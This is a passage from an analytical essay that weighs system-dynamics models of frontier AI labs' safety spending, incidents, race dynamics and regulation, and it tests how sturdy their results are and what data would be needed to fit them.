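| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.76 |

The incident figures are long-run levels with the baseline at 5 per cent. When the labs match half of each other's increases in pace (c = 0.5), the push to A adds 19 per cent to their combined incidents, compared with 9 per cent if B ignores A. When they match nine-tenths (c = 0.9), it adds 79 per cent, and B has almost as many incidents as A even though only A was pushed. The combined increase in pace is 0.3 ÷ (1 − c), so a small error in estimating c changes the result far more when c is high. At c = 1 the labs' pace never settles.

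Strong matching is also slow to show its full effect. If each lab responds a quarter late and c = 0.9, the pair takes about a year and a half to complete half of the eventual rise. Anyone who measured the race after two quarters would badly underestimate it.

The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices, which suggests that c is above zero for people in that setting. There is no sound way to turn their odds into a value of c for companies. The labs in this model also follow a fixed rule, whereas those in the game-theoretic race models choose the action with the highest payoff.

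The rule breaks down when labs slow down. If something initially slowed A by 0.3 and c were 0.9, A's pace would fall by 1.58 from a starting point of 1, putting it below zero, which is impossible. The same linear relationship therefore can't hold for both speedups and slowdowns. Rivals may also match each other's slowdowns less than their speedups.

A RAND model of competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) also links two competitors through feedback, but its competitors are whole economies. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in technology, use and hardware, and RAND uses it to study when a temporary lead becomes permanent. A fuller version of the two-lab model would need similar feedback, because a lab that falls behind may become unable to fund either speed or safety.

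### The AI Safety Camp model

The two-lab model treats the pressure to speed up as an outside input and leaves out regulation. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, models both. They built their model during the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of volunteers do safety research.

The model has three layers, which from bottom to top are Reality, Perception and Response. In Reality, AI capabilities help produce further capabilities, and safety research both benefits from capabilities and competes with them. The results feed into Perception, which covers present harms and the risk of future ones. Perception feeds into Response, where public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape regulation, which then limits the growth of capabilities. The worked model's concern equation serves the same function as Perception and Response, but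 within a single company.

WillPetillo and colleagues found that the response to a harm weakens and slows at each step on the way to a new law, as it does in the courts. If each of five steps passed on 80 per cent of the force it received, only 33 per cent would get through. They therefore think a modest transparency law could matter a lot if it sped up the response to later incidents. They also look for steps that amplify the response. The public may react to what an incident implies about the future as well as to the harm it did, and a politician may act before voters demand it. In the five-step example, one amplifying step would have to triple the force to make up for the losses.

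A smaller companion model gives a condition for stopping growth that feeds on itself. It has a growing capacity and a limiter, such as regulation, that tries to catch up. The simplest equations that behave as the team describes are

capacity next year = capacity + a × gap

limiter next year = limiter + g × gap

where the gap is capacity minus limiter. The gap changes by a factor of 1 + a − g each year, so everything depends on whether g is larger than a. Suppose capacity starts at 10, the limiter at 0, and a is 20 per cent.

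| g | What happens to capacity |
|---|---|
| 15% | Grows exponentially |
| 20% | Grows by 2 every year |
| 21% | Levels off at 210 |
| 30% | Levels off at 30 |

The team stresses that the ratio of g to a determines the shape of the curve, while other quantities, such as the starting capacity, change only its scale. That is true of these equations, but the scale could determine whether people survive. A society whose regulation barely outpaced capabilities would meet the condition and still end up with 21 times its starting capacity. If a dangerous threshold lay at 50, the society would cross it long before growth stopped.

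The team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's inputs to see how much the results change. They cite limited time and tools, and say that results that held only under very precise settings would be a sign of error. Without that analysis, nobody can tell which of the model's findings are robust.

Their method makes the gap more serious. When the simulation produced an implausible outcome, they revised the model's logic. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but a model tuned to match its builders' intuitions can't count as evidence for those intuitions. They do regard the simulation mainly as a consistency check, and think most of the value comes from having to spell out what causes what.

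### How sturdy the worked model's results are

The worked model is small enough to test here. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations. A crude version of that test sets three of the invented numbers to a low and a high value and runs every combination, always starting from a lab with one incident a quarter and a safety share of 10 per cent. One unit of concern adds 2 or 7 points to the safety share instead of 5, the new release pace is 1.25 or 1.75, and the cut to the baseline is 1 or 3 points.

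Incidents rise in all eight combinations, by between 20 and 96 per cent. Any positive numbers would produce a rise, because faster releases add weaknesses and a lower baseline removes fewer of them. The finding about spending is less secure, because the safety share gets back to 10 per cent in only four of the eight cases and stays at 8.1 per cent in the worst.

The policy result for the 10 per cent floor can also change. If a unit of concern adds only 2 points, the share settles at 9.2 per cent after the original change, so the floor binds and lowers long-run incidents from 1.62 to 1.50. The floor has no long-run effect only if a unit of concern adds at least 4 points, and nobody has measured how many points it adds at any lab.

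Changing what a model includes can matter more than changing its numbers. Sterman's *All Models Are Wrong* (2002) gives the example of DICE, an influential model of climate and the economy by William Nordhaus. Nordhaus estimated from data that about 64 per cent of carbon emissions stayed in the atmosphere. The model treated the other 36 per cent as gone for good, but in reality forests and oceans absorb carbon, fill up and release some of it again. Sterman reports that correcting this increases the warming the model predicts from a given amount of emissions and weakens Nordhaus's case for low carbon taxes.

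The worked model has the same flaw. Once a weakness is fixed it never returns, but at a real lab it could return with the next model. If a fifth of all fixes failed in this way, incidents after the change would settle at 1.66 a quarter instead of 1.46. Staff in the worked model also fix the same fraction of the stock of weaknesses however large it gets, so the lab can't collapse like the overloaded crews that Rudolph and Repenning simulated. The model may therefore underestimate how badly a lab in serious trouble would do.

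Barlas (1994) argues in *Model Validation in System Dynamics* that modellers should check each equation against what people know of the real system, and then run the model under extreme conditions, before they compare its output with history, because a model can match the past for the wrong reasons. The two-lab model fails the extreme-conditions test when strong matching produces a negative release pace. The one-lab model does better, since weaknesses and incidents fall towards zero when the lab stops releasing, as one would expect.

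Even if the worked model matched history, that would be weak support for it. Safety effort and incidents both rose at frontier labs in 2026. The worked model would reproduce this, but so would a model in which more capable AI drove both increases. Barlas prefers to compare patterns, such as the length of a cycle or the height of a peak, but no lab yet has enough history to show such a pattern. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, found that specialists still disagree about how strongly a match with past data supports a model.

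### The charge of false precision

Some critics, including Coyle (1999), who works in system dynamics, think people should not put numbers on things like concern at all. *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* considers a company that wants to score its ability to carry out its emergency plans from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.5, can it carry out half of the plans, and if so, which half? Or can it half carry out each plan, and what is half a plan?

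Coyle also shows that combining such scores can produce errors that grow quickly with the number of factors. Three factors of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, but if the weakest factor determines the outcome, the answer should be 0.5, four times as much. With ten factors, the product is about 500 times too small. The same problem can arise in the AI Safety Camp model, which puts its quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for capabilities meaning full artificial general intelligence. Modellers have to decide whether weak public awareness and weak political will multiply or whether the weaker of the two sets the limit, and the choice could change the result several-fold.

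Coyle's main example is a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Maya civilisation. Archaeologists had suggested that Maya rulers responded to threats to their prestige by building more monuments, which took workers away from farming and caused hunger and further threats. A diagram was enough to show that this loop could produce a collapse. The modellers then added numbers. For example, they assumed that rulers averaged their monument building over 75 years, a period for which Coyle finds no evidence. In the simulation, about three million people died within ten years and the population soon fell to a minute fraction of one person, although millions of Maya live in Guatemala today.

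The usual defence of guessing a number is that leaving it out is also a guess. Jay Forrester, whom Sterman quotes, wrote that omitting a variable amounts to giving it zero effect, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". A modeller who drops concern because nobody can measure it is therefore making a stronger claim than one who guesses its effect. In the worked model, if concern had no effect on spending, the safety share would stay at 8 per cent after the change and incidents would settle at 1.88 a quarter.

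The precision of the figure of 50 unresolved weaknesses is also harmless, even though nobody can count a lab's weaknesses, because the figure only sets the unit. If each weakness counted as two, with twice as many arriving and each causing half as many incidents, every result for incidents and spending would stay the same. However, the conclusion about the spending floor does depend on the figure of 5 points of spending per unit of concern.

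WillPetillo and colleagues answer that numbers made them less certain, because assumptions they had never noticed became uncomfortable once they had to calculate with them. This is a good defence of building a model, but it applies less to readers who see only the finished graph, and the team offers its model to activists and policymakers, who may never look at the equations. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a 2025 paper in favour of using simulations to test AI policy, argues that simulations are valuable for revealing side effects rather than for prediction. The worked model's best result is of that kind, since it reveals the possibility that a spending floor does nothing, whatever the exact level of incidents.

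Specialists have argued about this since the 1980s. The modeller Jack Homer, who helped write a rebuttal of Coyle, suggests a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. A model earns an A if strong evidence supports both its structure and its behaviour, a B if strong evidence supports only one, and a C if it supports neither. A diagram can never earn more than a B, because nobody can run it to see how it behaves. But other members of the society argue in *Why we do not always simulate* that a project without data or simulation can be just as rigorous.

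The worked model would get a C by Homer's standard. Its structure draws on research in factories, software teams and spaceflight, and nobody has tested its behaviour against a lab. Homer accepts that a simulation with so little evidence may be no more reliable than a good diagram. This simulation is still useful because it shows that the floor's effect depends on whether concern adds more or less than 4 points, which a diagram with the same arrows couldn't have shown.

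### What it would take to fit a model to a lab

No researcher appears to have published a model of these loops that fits a frontier lab's own records of safety spending and incidents.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes its 75 per cent risk and its 18 months of rapid progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and states that they are not estimates of any lab. It then adjusts the strength of competition until the simulated labs put half their computing power into capability research, a share that is also an assumption. If the period of rapid progress is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that share.

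*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how companies and customers use AI tests, comes closer. It rates how well data support each assumption behind one of its main results, and it bases one delay on how often eight frontier labs release models. But its frequency of incidents is a judgement informed by the AI Incident Database.

Other models don't try to fit data. Liu and Triantis based theirs on earlier theories of learning and forgetting, and race models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), derive what rational companies would do. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well labs' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

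Public incident counts can't fill the gap. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked them in a field with unusually good records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The paper compared 85 months of these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage.

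The two series were barely correlated, at 0.12 where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise the figure much. When the researchers sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent expected by chance. A model fitted to the press-based series would have mostly reflected press coverage. Public counts for chatbots and agents are probably no better.

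To fit the worked model, a researcher would need records like these for every quarter:

| Part of the model | Records needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Release pace | Dates of releases, and how much each one changed | Mostly public |
| Safety share | Staff time and computing power spent on safety, under one definition | Labs |
| Fixing rate | When staff found each weakness, and when they confirmed the fix | Labs |
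| Incidents | When each happened and when staff noticed it, with hours of use | Labs, and regulators in part |
| Concern | Changes to budgets and schedules after each incident | Labs |
| Matching between rivals | Planned release dates, and why managers moved them | Labs |

Release dates alone wouldn't show how strongly labs match each other's pace. Two labs might speed up together because both had just received the same new chips. A researcher would also need to see the plans each lab had made before its rival's launch.

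The stock of weaknesses is the hardest part of the model to estimate, but a lab could use a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 30 weaknesses, another team working separately finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found a third of all weaknesses, its 20 are a third of the total, which is therefore about 60. The true figure would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the weaknesses that are easy to spot.

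Even with perfect records, serious incidents are too rare for a modeller to learn much from them. In the worked model, the average rises from 1 to 1.46 incidents a quarter, but real incidents would occur irregularly. A lab averaging one a quarter would have none in 37 per cent of quarters. To be reasonably sure that the average had risen that much, a researcher would need nearly 12 years of data on either side of the change. If the lab also recorded near misses, and these were 20 times as common and rose in the same proportion, about seven months on either side would be enough.
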